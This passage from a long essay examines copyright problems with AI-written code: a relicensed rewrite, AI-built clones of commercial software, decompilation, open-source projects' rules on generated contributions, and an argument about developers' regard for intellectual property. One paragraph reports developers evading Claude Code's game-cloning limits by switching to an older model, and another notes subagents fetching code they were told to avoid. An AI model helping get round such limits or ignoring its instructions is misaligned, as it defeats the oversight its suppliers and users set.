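Companies may be cautious too. Kladaric quotes an Nvidia employee, not speaking for the company, who doubted that its lawyers would approve version 7 "under any circumstances whatsoever". Companies could already use chardet in closed products if they met the LGPL's known condition. Blanchard removed that condition but introduced an unknown risk for them.

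It is also unclear whether the new licence removes the obstacle to including the program in Python's standard library. Meeker notes that the Python Software Foundation's guidance lists only the Academic Free License 2.1 and the Apache License 2.0 for contributions, although she expects other permissive licences to pose no problem.

The dispute matters beyond chardet because copyleft has always depended partly on the cost of rewriting. A company would usually rather comply with the GPL than pay engineers for months to rewrite a program. If the rewrite takes five days, copyleft still stops people from copying the code but gives them much less reason to accept its terms. Ronacher welcomes this because he sees the GPL as a restriction on sharing. Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, regrets it and thinks "the wrong side may have won". Yet he advises against rejecting an AI-written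 program on legal grounds if tests have confirmed that it has little in common with other works.

Some projects are nevertheless moving towards copyleft. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's Mac computers, is moving all its repositories from the MIT licence to the GPL. According to the Russian-language report *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), makers of commercial clones had taken unfinished code, published adapted versions without credit, and used AI tools to hide where some of the code came from.

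The GPL will help Asahi against companies that copy its code openly and keep their changes secret, but it will do less about disguised copying. Publishing a rewritten file without the notice probably already broke the MIT licence if the file still contains Asahi's protected expression, and neither licence applies if it contains none.

### Clones of commercial software

Companies that keep their source code secret now face a similar problem. In autumn 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to build open-source replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop and Premiere. Guadamuz notes in *Recreating Adobe* (2026) that the model had been out for just over two weeks. Thomas's company, ArtCraft, describes the programs as clean-room versions based on public specifications and watching how Adobe's software behaves. The image editor, for example, uses Adobe's published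 description of the Photoshop file format.

The programs are early versions. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* reports that they reproduce only part of what Adobe's software does, and that ArtCraft has since added word-processing, spreadsheet, presentation and design programs. The post's claim that this makes copyright in commercial software effectively pointless goes too far, because copyright never stopped competitors from imitating what a program does. AI has made imitation cheaper, but selling unauthorised copies of Photoshop is still unlawful.

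ArtCraft has one advantage over Blanchard, because Adobe doesn't publish its source code and Claude probably trained on little or none of it. But outsiders can't check the result as they checked chardet, because only Adobe can compare its source code with ArtCraft's. Guadamuz points out that no outsider knows how much Claude wrote or whether the clean-room claim would hold up if examined. When he asked Claude about its abilities, its answer included a warning that it can't always detect when its code resembles something in its training data.

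ArtCraft also faces risks that a clean room does not remove. Adobe could claim copyright in its icons and other artwork if ArtCraft copied them, and someone who independently invents a patented method can still infringe the patent. Many commercial licences forbid reverse engineering, so a customer who studies a program this way may break a contract without infringing copyright.

How the developer studies the program also matters. Black-box work involves giving the program inputs and observing the outputs, while white-box work involves examining the code itself, often by decompiling it (turning the finished program back into something like source code). EU law lets lawful users observe a program to learn how it works, but allows decompilation without the owner's permission only for limited purposes, mainly to make programs work together. A company could not rely on the decompilation exception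 to decompile Photoshop and build a substitute with substantially similar code.

Some tools blur this distinction. Walled Culture presents one, called REA, as a way to copy a program's features without its source code, but REA lets an agent inspect the program's machine code, explain how a feature works and then build its own version. If the same agent does all of this, it does the work of both of Compaq's teams without the separation between them.

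Hobbyists who rebuild old video games depart further from the clean-room method. Many try to write source code that compiles into exactly the same machine code as the original game. They can check every attempt automatically, so the work suits AI agents well. Guadamuz thinks decompiled code is unlikely to share any text with the original source code, but that is a poor defence when the code compiles into a copy of the game. Hobbyists usually leave out the art and music, which reduces the copying but doesn't eliminate it.

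Decompiling a game used to take years. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) reported in October that the site decomp.dev was closing because AI had made decompilation too easy. The site's operators also complained of "bad actors" who abused the published code, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026). McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some other communities had also given up by November.

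Suppliers have begun to restrict such work. Anthropic has confirmed limits on using Claude Code to clone games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. Some users say that Claude Code also refuses other reverse engineering. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, Constantin (2026) reports complaints from developers that the rule blocks games they have been hired to work on. The limits are easy to avoid for now. One developer whose work Opus 5.5 refused switched to an older Claude model.

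### A procedure for a defensible rewrite

Suppose Piet wants to replace Ruth's GPL library of date and time functions with a new one under the MIT licence. He should first ask her for another licence. She wrote the library alone, so she can grant one without consulting anybody. Even if she charges for it, the licence may cost less than a rewrite. Meeker warns that maintaining a separate version is almost always harder and more expensive than complying with the original licence.

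If Ruth refuses, Piet can take these steps:

1. He asks a colleague, Noor, to study the library and write a specification. For `to_seconds`, it would say that the function accepts numbers followed by "h", "m" or "s" and returns the total in seconds. It should leave out Ruth's internal names and the order of her steps, and a second person should check this. But the line between function and expression is uncertain, and a specification that follows her code statement by statement could itself be a derivative work.

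2. Noor writes new tests from the specification and runs Ruth's library to record its answers, including odd ones such as 0 for "90". She should not copy Ruth's test files into the new project, because they are also under the GPL. Passing the tests shows that the new library behaves like the old one, but reveals nothing about whether anyone copied it.

3. A programmer who has never seen Ruth's code directs the model, on a computer that doesn't contain the library and can't download it. Blanchard's experience shows that instructions alone aren't enough, because his subagents fetched old code anyway. If possible, the programmer should use a model that finished training before Ruth published her library. With any other model, the wall keeps her code out of the prompts but not out of the training data.

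4. The team keeps every prompt, file access and version of the code, with dates. These records can show what the model read while it worked, but not what it learned in training. They may also help Ruth. The most damaging fact about the chardet rewrite, the reading of `universaldetector.py`, comes from Blanchard's own transcripts.

5. Someone outside the writing team compares the result with every version of Ruth's library. They should read the matching passages, compare the structure, and run the same checks on unrelated libraries that do the same job. If those libraries share the same features with Ruth's, the task probably explains the resemblance. A high score is a reason to rewrite the matching parts, but a low one doesn't prove that the team copied nothing.

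6. Piet publishes the library under a new name and leaves Ruth's where it is. Users can then decide for themselves whether to switch, and nobody receives the new code through a routine update. The name has no effect on copyright, however. If the new library contains enough of Ruth's protected code, it still needs her permission.

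## Setting a project's rules for AI-written contributions

Piet can record how his own team wrote a library, but most open-source projects also take code from strangers. A maintainer sees the proposed changes, called a patch, but not how the contributor produced them. Projects have long relied on the contributor's word, and now have to decide how far to trust it when a model wrote part of the patch.

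### What a contributor certifies

Many projects ask contributors to accept the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that they have the right to submit their code. Linux introduced it in 2004, while the software company SCO was suing IBM over code in the Linux kernel. Contributors accept it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address to each commit (a saved set of changes).

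QEMU's *Code provenance*, the contribution rules of a program that emulates one kind of computer on another, reproduces the full text. The contributor certifies one of three things:

- (a) she created the code "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- (b) the code is based on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets her submit it;
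- (c) someone who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave her the code, and she hasn't changed it.

The certificate gives the project a named person to ask about the code, but she doesn't promise to pay if someone sues.

Generated code fits none of the three clauses well. Clause (c) requires a person to have certified the code, which a model can't do. Clause (b) requires Lena to know which earlier work the code came from, which her tool rarely shows. Clause (a) comes closest because it allows for partial authorship, and nobody can stop Lena from submitting generated lines that have no owner. But only clause (b) includes the words "to the best of my knowledge". If Ruth owns the lines, Lena's statement under clause (a) that she has the right to submit them is false, even if she believed it.

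Programmers who write by hand can also reproduce code they half remember. But they have some idea of what they have read, whereas Lena has no idea what her model was trained on.

### Projects that refuse generated code

Gentoo, a Linux distribution, has one of the broadest bans. Górny (2024) announced that Gentoo's council had voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid any content "created with the assistance of" AI language tools. Taken literally, this covers code a person typed herself after asking a chatbot how to fix a bug.

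heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* lists Górny's reasons as copyright, quality and ethics, including energy use and the treatment of workers. On copyright, he wrote that AI companies "don't give a damn" about infringement. That is a complaint about how companies build models, and it doesn't show that a particular patch contains copied code. The council can reconsider the ban for a tool that raises none of the three concerns. A model trained only on permissively licensed code might meet the copyright concern and still fail on the other two.

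The operating system NetBSD bases its rule more directly on licensing. NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) records that the project extended an existing rule on "tainted" code on 15 May 2024. The older rule told developers who commit other people's code to check its licence and ask the authors whether they had copied anything. NetBSD now presumes that generated code is tainted, and developers need "prior written approval by core", the project's leadership group, to commit it, according to the text in Slashdot's *NetBSD Bans AI-Generated Code*.

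Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024) explains that a model could bring in code under a proprietary or incompatible licence. NetBSD publishes most of its code under permissive licences, so a copied GPL function would impose conditions that NetBSD's users don't expect. The presumption fits the older rule, since a developer can ask a human author where her code came from, but models are poor at identifying the source of theirs. Neither Gentoo nor NetBSD appears to have relaxed its rule since.

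QEMU had a similar ban for about a year and a half. In June 2025 QEMU reasoned that contributors could not credibly certify clause (b) or (c) while there was no broad agreement on how generated code is licensed. It discounted AI suppliers' assurances because of their conflict of interest. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging if they kept its output out of their patches.

QEMU then narrowed the ban in steps. In *docs/code-provenance*, Bonzini invited contributors to request exceptions by explaining why their certification would be credible in a particular case. He added that an exception would not "solve the AI copyright problem". In September 2025, a developer proposed an exception in QEMU's *docs/code-provenance* for mechanical changes with little creative content.

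In May, Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed generally relaxing the project's AI rules, partly because projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not had serious legal trouble. That is weak evidence that the risk is low, since copied code can go unnoticed for years. His draft addresses the risk by allowing AI mainly for contributions the project could easily remove: tests, documentation, mechanical changes, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Contributors would need a maintainer's agreement for anything larger.

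Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to that last provision, asking why one maintainer should be able to waive the limits if they exist to contain the damage from copied code. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer can judge whether code is so specific to QEMU that accidental copying is very unlikely. This argument works for code that connects two parts of QEMU, but much less well for a general routine that many projects need, such as a parser.

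In December 2026 QEMU replaced its ban with limited acceptance, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). Contributors must mark generated code with an "AI-used-for" label, take responsibility for it, and write their own messages to maintainers. The new rules don't yet cover large changes, which the developers had not agreed on.

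Libreboot, which makes free start-up firmware, also gave up a total ban in November 2026. It now tries to reduce AI-generated contributions but allows exceptions, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026). Other projects are moving toward bans. OpenNET reports that OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, bans generated code, and *Add QEP428* (nyalldawson, 2026) proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS.

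### Accepting code if a person answers for it

The Linux kernel accepts generated code as long as a human contributor takes responsibility for it. Its developers agreed on this at a meeting in late 2025 and published rules with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The submitter must review all the generated code and make sure it meets the kernel's licensing requirements, including compatibility with GPL version 2, but the rules include no method for checking compliance.

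Contributors also had to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model. Developers argued about this tag for most of 2026. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, wanted to drop the model names as free advertising, and a September copy of *coding assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation has the shorter "Assisted-by: LLM". Layton (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed abolishing the tag because many people ignored it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that he wanted to know which patches were AI-assisted so that he could review them accordingly. At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting patches.

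A developer on the Linux kernel mailing list's *coding-assistants* thread found the tag on 706 commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. For Linux 7.3 the share was about 10% of 18,533 commits, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). These figures don't measure compliance, because nobody knows how many contributors used AI. If AI was used in 15% of the 7.3 commits, two-thirds of those carried the tag, but if it was used in 40%, only a quarter did.

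On 8 October 2026 the maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and Kroah-Hartman now supports that. According to a meeting report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but the contributor can explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the change. The change had wide support but was not yet in the kernel's documentation on 16 October. It doesn't affect the DCO.

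Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejects any "stupid rules" against particular tools. He joked that the project might as well ban compilers to make developers prove they understand their programs. That is a good reply to people who doubt the competence of AI users, but it doesn't address provenance, because a model may add somebody else's code rather than just translate the programmer's, as a compiler does.

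Dropping the tag loses useful evidence, as the blog LPAR says, because cover letters stay in the mailing list's archive and usually don't enter the permanent history of the code. The blog also warns that the kernel's GPL will become unenforceable, since applicants for US copyright registration must disclose generated material. This is exaggerated for a program with so much handwritten code, and the tag marked whole commits without showing which lines a model wrote.

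Fedora, another Linux distribution, approved a similar policy in October 2025. Under *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025), contributors vouch for the "license compliance" of what they submit, and "the contributor is always the author". The statement about authorship settles who is responsible within Fedora, but a project can't make someone an author under copyright law. Contributors must disclose AI use when they take a significant part of a contribution from a tool "without changes", a requirement that was not in the first draft, according to LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025). A contributor who renames a few variables could argue that she doesn't have to disclose AI use.

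### Checking the tool's terms and the output

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of projects, published guidance in 2023 that allows contributors to submit generated code under two conditions. First, the tool's terms must not restrict the output in ways that conflict with the Open Source Definition. Second, at least one of these must be true: the output would not be protected by copyright even if a person had written it, it contains no third-party material, or the contributor has permission to use any such material and follows its licence. To check for third-party material, contributors can rely on a tool that flags matches with its training data, or on a code scan. Apache also recommends naming the tool on a "Generated-by" line.

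A loose reading of the condition about terms in Apache's guidance is more sensible than a strict one. A strict reading would exclude code from OpenAI's tools, because OpenAI bans using its output to develop competing models, and this ban resembles the restrictions on fields of use that the Open Source Definition prohibits. But the ban doesn't bind the people who later download the project.

The second condition deals directly with copied code, and it is the only one of these rules that specifies what a contributor should check. However, a scan can miss a copy.

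### Can anyone certify generated code?

Red Hat, the software company that sponsors Fedora, thinks the DCO can stay as it is. Its lawyers argue that the certificate never required every line to be the contributor's own creative work. They say developers have always signed off on routine code that copyright may not protect, and that the important thing is for a person to take responsibility. QEMU's own rules partly support this, since people who suggest changes too trivial for copyright need not sign off on them.

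Bonzini, who works for Red Hat, replies in his proposal that the DCO is about the right to submit code, "not about 'creative expression'". Red Hat's argument shows that a contributor can certify code that nobody owns, but it doesn't cover code that belongs to someone else, and Red Hat concedes that models may occasionally replicate existing code. The company relies on attentive developers to catch this, which Bonzini considers impractical. He also points out that volunteers have no legal department, so even an unfounded claim could distract them from their work for a long time.

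Lena can't know where her generated lines came from, as supporters of bans point out. But maintainers could never verify sign-offs either, and accepted them because false ones seemed rare. If models copy as seldom as GitHub found in 2021, nearly all honest sign-offs on short generated passages will be true. The risk of copying grows with the amount of generated code and is higher for widely copied routines. A limit on the size and type of generated contributions, as in QEMU's draft, therefore fits the licensing risk better than a rule that treats all generated code alike.

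### Four hundred lines under three rules

Suppose Ruth runs a calendar project under the MIT licence, and Lena sends her 400 lines of code for importing files from other calendars. Lena wrote 150 of the lines herself. A coding agent generated the other 250, a parser that she left unchanged. Neither of them knows that 40 lines of the parser come from a program licensed under version 3 of the GPL, with the variables renamed.

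| | Ban | Disclosure and responsibility | Terms and licence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lena must do | Write the parser herself without AI, or withdraw the feature | Sign off on all 400 lines and state that a model wrote the parser | Check the tool's terms, scan the parser, sign off and name the tool |
| What Ruth can verify | Very little if Lena stays silent | That Lena signed and can explain the code | The tool's terms and the scan, which she can repeat |
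| What helps if copying comes to light a year later | Proof that the project forbade such code | A label that leads to Lena's other generated patches | The same label, and a scan as evidence of care |

If Lena obeys the ban, the 40 lines never enter the project. If she ignores it, Ruth is worse off than under the other rules, because Lena has a reason to hide which code the agent wrote. A scan might have found the copy before Ruth accepted it, but the new variable names make that less likely.

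Once GPL code is in the project, Ruth faces the same legal problem under all three rules. She has distributed the code without meeting the GPL's conditions, and so have companies that put her project into closed products. A court may award lower damages if she had a careful policy, but the policy doesn't excuse the infringement. She can still use the GPL's 30-day period for correcting a first violation.

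She should arrange a clean-room rewrite of the 40 lines, publish a new version and warn her users. Her old releases still contain the copied code, so she has to either withdraw them or add the missing notices and offer them under the GPL. The Linux kernel's maintainers could not choose the second option, because version 3 of the GPL is incompatible with the kernel's licence.

This takes more work if other parts of the project have come to rely on the parser's internal structure, and Ruth may then have to rewrite far more than 40 lines. She can prepare for this by accepting generated code only in parts that the project could do without, and by requiring the label in the commit itself, so that it is still there a year later. Lena would then send the parser and her own 150 lines as separate commits, so that Ruth could find and replace the parser without searching through Lena's code.

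## Judging the argument that developers have shown little regard for intellectual property

These contribution rules assume that programmers care about the terms on which other people share their work. Thomas Ptacek, a developer at the cloud-hosting company Fly.io, thinks the profession's record shows that they don't. He makes this argument in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2 June 2025), an essay defending coding models against programmers who dismiss them. The essay drew 695 comments in two hours on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers.

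### What Ptacek says

Only a short passage of the essay concerns licensing. Ptacek describes developers who notice that a model's output resembles code from public GitHub repositories and get angry about the licence. He writes, "If you're a lawyer, I defer," but he tells these developers, in much cruder words, to keep the complaint to themselves, because "no profession has demonstrated more contempt for intellectual property."

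His examples come mostly from entertainment. He writes that the typical developer treats famous films and music as common property, and that developers have fought legal protections that hindered media-sharing sites and built worldwide piracy networks when they lost. He thinks people who don't believe in intellectual property should stop invoking it. He adds that models digest code more thoroughly than human readers do. He also argues that someone who thinks a typeface designer has no claim to the shapes of letters can hardly be possessive about a standard data structure.

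Ptacek leaves the question of whether training is lawful to lawyers. He also limits his argument to software. On art, music and writing, he says "I got nothing" and is inclined to believe the sceptics. He does not excuse people who ship copied code, because he holds developers responsible for whatever they add to a project, whether or not they use a model.

As the comments piled up, he explained that he wasn't necessarily trying to persuade his critics. He wanted to disrupt "a static, unproductive equilibrium of uninformed arguments". That accounts for the tone, but other people now repeat the passage as an argument, so it is worth setting out as one:

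1. Developers have shown more contempt for intellectual property than any other profession.
2. People who have shown contempt for a right are not entitled to complain when someone violates their own.
3. Each developer who objects to AI companies' use of code shares in the profession's contempt.
4. Therefore, these developers are not entitled to object.

Ptacek doesn't state the claim about each developer, but without it the conclusion doesn't apply to anyone in particular.

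### How developers have treated other people's work

Ptacek gives no figures. Complaints about programmers pirating software go back at least to 1976, when Bill Gates wrote an open letter to hobbyists who were sharing copies of Microsoft's first product, Altair BASIC, on paper tape. According to *My Software Is Being Pirated*, fewer than 10% of Altair BASIC users had bought it. The same post quotes one of the makers of the game World of Goo, who about 32 years later put its piracy rate at about 90%. Both figures come from sellers with a grievance. If they are roughly right, hobbyist programmers in the 1970s behaved much like ordinary gamers in the 2000s, which doesn't support the claim that programmers are worse than everyone else.

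There is a little evidence about what programmers think. David Burton, who ran a small software company, polled visitors to its booth at a trade show in Washington in October 1994. Of the 56 people who answered, 49 were programmers. He asked them about patents on software and about copyright in a program's "look and feel", which would stop a competitor from imitating its screens and menus even if the competitor wrote all the code himself. Burton (1996), in *Software Developers Want Changes in Patent and Copyright Law*, reports these answers from the 49:

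| | Software patents | "Look and feel" copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Impedes software development | 39 (79.6%) | 42 (85.7%) |
| Promotes it | 4 (8.2%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| The US should abolish it | 29 (59.2%) | 38 (77.6%) |
| The US should keep it | 13 (26.5%) | 7 (14.3%) |

This is a weak poll. It is more than thirty years old, and the respondents were whoever stopped at the booth. Burton began one question by saying that many other countries did not allow software patents, which probably made respondents more likely to favour abolishing them. Even a random sample of 49 would give the 59.2% figure a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

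The poll also asked about the wrong rights for Ptacek's argument. Both rights stop programmers from using code they wrote themselves, and if Burton is right about his colleagues, that is why the respondents disliked them. He sums up the rule they preferred as "if you wrote it, it was yours". He adds that most programmers support copyright against direct copying, although he didn't ask them about it. A programmer with these views could object to a word-for-word copy of Ruth's function today without changing her mind, but she would find it harder to object to a model that had only learned Ruth's method.

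Burton found that only three of the 49 programmers said they searched for patents before publishing or selling their software, and 33 said they did not. This looks like indifference, but there is also a selfish legal reason not to search, because a company that knows about a patent may have to pay more if it infringes it.

Studies of what programmers do are more useful. Sebastian Baltes and Stephan Diehl looked for non-trivial Java snippets that had been copied into public GitHub projects from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The site's licence lets anyone reuse this code if they credit the source and put adapted versions under a compatible licence. In *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects* (2019), Baltes and Diehl estimate that programmers credited at most a quarter of the copied snippets as the licence required. At most 1.8%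 of the projects with copied code used it in a way compatible with the licence. In the accompanying surveys, almost half of the developers admitted copying from the site without credit, and about two-thirds did not know the licence or what it required.

This is the best evidence Ptacek could cite, better than his own examples. The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* complain that Copilot reproduces code without its author's name, and Baltes and Diehl found that programmers routinely do the same to each other. But this is weak evidence of contempt for a licence if the programmers had never heard of it. People who answer questions on Stack Overflow also expect readers to copy their code, and many may not care about credit.

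Programmers also misunderstand licences they have heard of. In *Do Software Developers Understand Open Source Licenses?* (2017), Almeida, Murphy and colleagues asked 375 people, most of them developers, about situations involving the GPL, the LGPL and the Mozilla Public License. The respondents agreed with a legal expert in 62% of 42 cases. They did well when a case involved one licence and struggled when it combined several.

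Companies that ignore the GPL have less excuse. *Scary Copyleft* (Mitchell, 2020) says that violations are rampant. Mitchell, a software licensing lawyer, has heard engineers estimate that an average branch of the electronics chain Best Buy stocks an armful of devices that run Linux with no source code available. When clients ask him what will happen if they break the GPL, he tells them that the risk is usually very low. His evidence is anecdotal and is about companies, but programmers built those devices, and some of them must have known about the violations.

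Other evidence suggests that developers do take intellectual property seriously. Fang (2025), in *What Happened to Piracy*, recounts how software companies led by Microsoft have fought piracy around the world since the mid-1990s and paid for lobbying groups that demanded harsher penalties. According to *Two Bits*, Kelty's study of free-software culture, free-software programmers don't reject intellectual property as a group. Many of them have spent years on licence headers, sign-offs and rules about tainted code.

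The evidence supports a weaker premise than Ptacek's. Programmers often reuse each other's code carelessly, and many dislike certain kinds of intellectual property. But none of these studies compares programmers with other professions, so they can't show whether programmers respect intellectual property less.

The evidence supports even less about an individual. If almost half of surveyed developers admit to copying without credit, a guess about whether a particular developer has done so would be right only about half the time. The people who object to AI training may also differ from developers in general. Someone who chose the GPL for her own library probably knows more about licences than the two-thirds who had never looked at Stack Overflow's. She may still be just as careless with other people's code, but no study has tested this.

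In a discussion on the Linux news site LWN in spring 2026, cypherpunks2 (2026), in *Well thought out and sensible position overall*, was puzzled that people who want to abolish copyright now accuse AI companies of theft. Nobody in the discussion had named such a person. Another reader, anton, asked for an example and suggested that the people who want to abolish copyright and the people who accuse AI companies of theft might be two groups with no overlap.

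### Whether a hypocrite can still be right

Some developers who object to the reuse of their code have surely infringed copyright themselves. Suppose a maintainer has pirated films for years and now complains that a coding model repeats her GPL function without the notice the licence requires. Anyone can check her complaint by entering the function's first line and reading the model's output. Her piracy has no bearing on the result and, at most, affects whether she is the right person to be indignant.

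Philosophers discuss this as the standing to blame. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), G. A. Cohen argues that a condemnation can be correct even when the person making it lacks the standing to do so. In *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), R. Jay Wallace argues that hypocritical blame is objectionable because someone who condemns others for what she allows herself gives her own interests more protection than theirs.

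Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argue in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018) that a person loses that standing only when she is disposed to blame others, but not herself, for breaking the same rule, and has no good reason for the difference. On their account, a developer who pirates films and thinks she shouldn't is weak-willed but not a hypocrite, so she may still blame others. In *The Standing to Blame* (2013), Macalester Bell doubts that hypocrisy takes away anyone's standing, because a hypocrite's criticism may still be deserved and may still get the wrongdoer to stop.

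Ptacek's argument makes most sense as a claim about who has standing to complain, because he leaves the law to lawyers and tells developers to be quiet rather than telling them they are wrong. This limits what he can achieve with it. Even if every programmer who pirates films stopped complaining, a programmer who pays for her films could make the same complaint. An AI company would be no closer to having permission, and Lena's employer would still have to decide whether to ship a suspicious function.

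The argument also applies to the AI companies. Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, and both it and OpenAI forbid some customers to use their services to build competing products. If contempt for other people's rights disqualifies a complaint, these companies could hardly object when somebody trains a rival model on their output. Ptacek's rule would disqualify complaints from almost everyone in the dispute, though this doesn't make him a hypocrite, since he runs neither company.

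Ptacek's point is better made as a demand for consistency. Developers who think intellectual property matters should stop pirating films, and those who think it doesn't should stop complaining about licences. That seems fair, but it doesn't favour the AI companies, because developers can comply by paying for their films. They can also reply that the two cases differ, and most of the replies to Ptacek try to explain how.

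### Programmers who agree, and an older criticism

Some developers thought Ptacek had a point. One, a self-described AI sceptic, agreed that technologists have long wanted rights for themselves that they deny to others. This developer said programmers had written tools to break copy protection, lifted code from public repositories to get products out, and built the cloud industry on open-source work, so it was insincere of them to complain about plagiarism now. Another described friends who used to oppose copyright fiercely and now make it a main argument against AI. Willison, who writes widely about coding models, shared the essay approvingly on the day it appeared but didn't mention the passage on licensing.

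Mitchell had made a more careful version of the criticism five years earlier, in *Programmer Power* (2020). He asks readers to forget what "software freedom" officially means and look at when programmers use the phrase. He finds that they mostly use it when something gets in their way, such as a gadget they can't modify or a library whose licence would make them share their own code. He concludes that they want power for themselves.

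Mitchell traces the attitude back to early hackers. Steven Levy's book *Hackers* describes a model railroad club whose members waited until dark and took the parts they needed from wherever they were kept. They were otherwise scrupulously honest and didn't think of it as stealing. Mitchell also notes that programmers call code speech when they want free speech protection, but call it "all function again" when someone claims intellectual property in it. Anyone who treats Ruth's function as expression when a model copies it, but as purely functional when a competitor does, is open to the same criticism.

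Mitchell's test is whether people who claim a benefit for themselves also insist on it for others, "especially others unlike them". *Dispelling AI Myths and Rhetoric* (2022), written after Copilot had repeated another programmer's LGPL code, at least partly passes. It anticipates the charge of hypocrisy by also objecting to the image generators Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney. Many programmers who were delighted by image generators in 2022 but alarmed by Copilot would fail.

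Mitchell, however, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Ptacek. He thinks people who allow themselves to mistreat outsiders will end up mistreating each other, and that the victims include independent developers, whose free work large companies turn into profit. He doesn't tell programmers to put up with such treatment. A maintainer who accepts his criticism has a reason to care about illustrators too, but she needn't stop caring about her own licence.

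### Group guilt and corporate scale

The best-known reply is *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, which the programmer and consultant Nikhil Suresh published on his blog, Ludicity. Suresh grants that many developers like piracy and argue about it in bad faith, but he denies that this makes it acceptable for enormous companies to "siphon billions of dollars of wealth from working class people". He would rather see Ptacek tell off Mark Zuckerberg than someone who has spent years maintaining Postgres, a free database that much of the economy depends on.

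Suresh is slightly unfair, because Ptacek never says that the companies' conduct is acceptable. But Suresh is right that a volunteer shouldn't have to answer for other people's downloads. Ptacek could reply that piracy was part of a shared culture, and that programmers who never pirated anything still enjoyed the tools and seldom criticised the people who built them. Some of that is probably true, but the same reasoning would disqualify musicians from complaining if their bandmates once shared songs online, and Ptacek believes the musicians' complaints.

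The point about scale is harder to judge. One person who downloads a film costs a studio the price of a ticket at most, whereas an AI company copies billions of lines and sells the result. Ptacek could answer that piracy is also large in total, and that developers have always been willing to harm other people's livelihoods. In his essay, he lists travel agents, floor brokers and record store clerks among the people whose jobs software replaced, and notes that open source did the same to companies that sold databases.

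The appeal to scale also weakens an individual maintainer's complaint. If a single download is trivial because the studio barely notices it, then Ruth's ten lines are trivial among billions, and she may lose less from the training than the studio lost from her. Someone who relies on scale therefore has to complain about what AI companies do to programmers or to open source as a whole, which is a good complaint but a different one from "they took my code".

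### Using copyright against copyright

A free-software programmer may say that opposing copyright is consistent with enforcing the GPL. Someone could want copyright abolished and still use the GPL in the meantime to keep shared code open.

In the LWN thread, a reader called bluca made the argument that best suits Ptacek's position. Bluca said that if copyright was only a means of making information free, programmers should celebrate when the law lets people train models on public material, and that those who object are serving the film industry's interests. He added that anyone can use the same freedom to train a model at home with open-source software. Another reader, pizza, replied that weakening copyright in this way benefits only those who take material on a large scale.

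Both are partly right. Small open projects do train on public code. But bluca goes too far when he says that European law lets everyone do this with "no questions asked", since owners can reserve their rights. Abolishing copyright also wouldn't give anyone the source code or parameters of a closed model, because a company can keep them secret. Copyleft supporters lose something when a company trains on shared code and shares nothing back, whatever they think of copyright in general. That is why Hong welcomes training on free software but wants the resulting models freed.

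The argument works only against programmers whose complaint about AI contradicts their own view of copying. As cypherpunks2 points out, nobody can consistently say that copying is never theft and also that AI companies steal by copying. He suggests several positions that would be consistent. One is that copyright shouldn't exist but is, for now, a way to limit the harm done by AI training. Another is that the law shouldn't let AI companies infringe while it punishes individuals for doing so.

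### Whether the law treats companies more gently

Many programmers think that copyright should be abolished, but that until then large companies should have to meet "the same standard as regular people", as a reader called Karellen put it on LWN. The user bluca replied that these companies already do.

The great majority of people who pirate music or films never pay anything, and most of those whom the record companies sued settled for a few thousand dollars in total. An American court ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset to pay far more, $222,000 for sharing 24 songs online, or $9,250 per song. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books comes to less per work, about $3,000 per book, but Anthropic negotiated that amount, while a jury set hers.

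Ptacek could therefore say that developers have enjoyed more leniency than they admit. Mitchell's point about the GPL supports him, since companies large and small mostly get away with breaking it. But individuals lack the money to test a doubtful legal theory in court. Orlo can spend years arguing that training is fair use, whereas a student who gets a letter from a film studio usually has to pay or hope the studio drops the matter.

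It is also unclear what would resolve the complaint. Courts could treat both sides equally by punishing AI companies as harshly as they punished Thomas-Rasset, or by not punishing individuals. Only the harsher option would help Ruth's library. A developer who would be just as happy with the lenient option is objecting to unfair enforcement, and should state the objection in those terms.

### Programming as art

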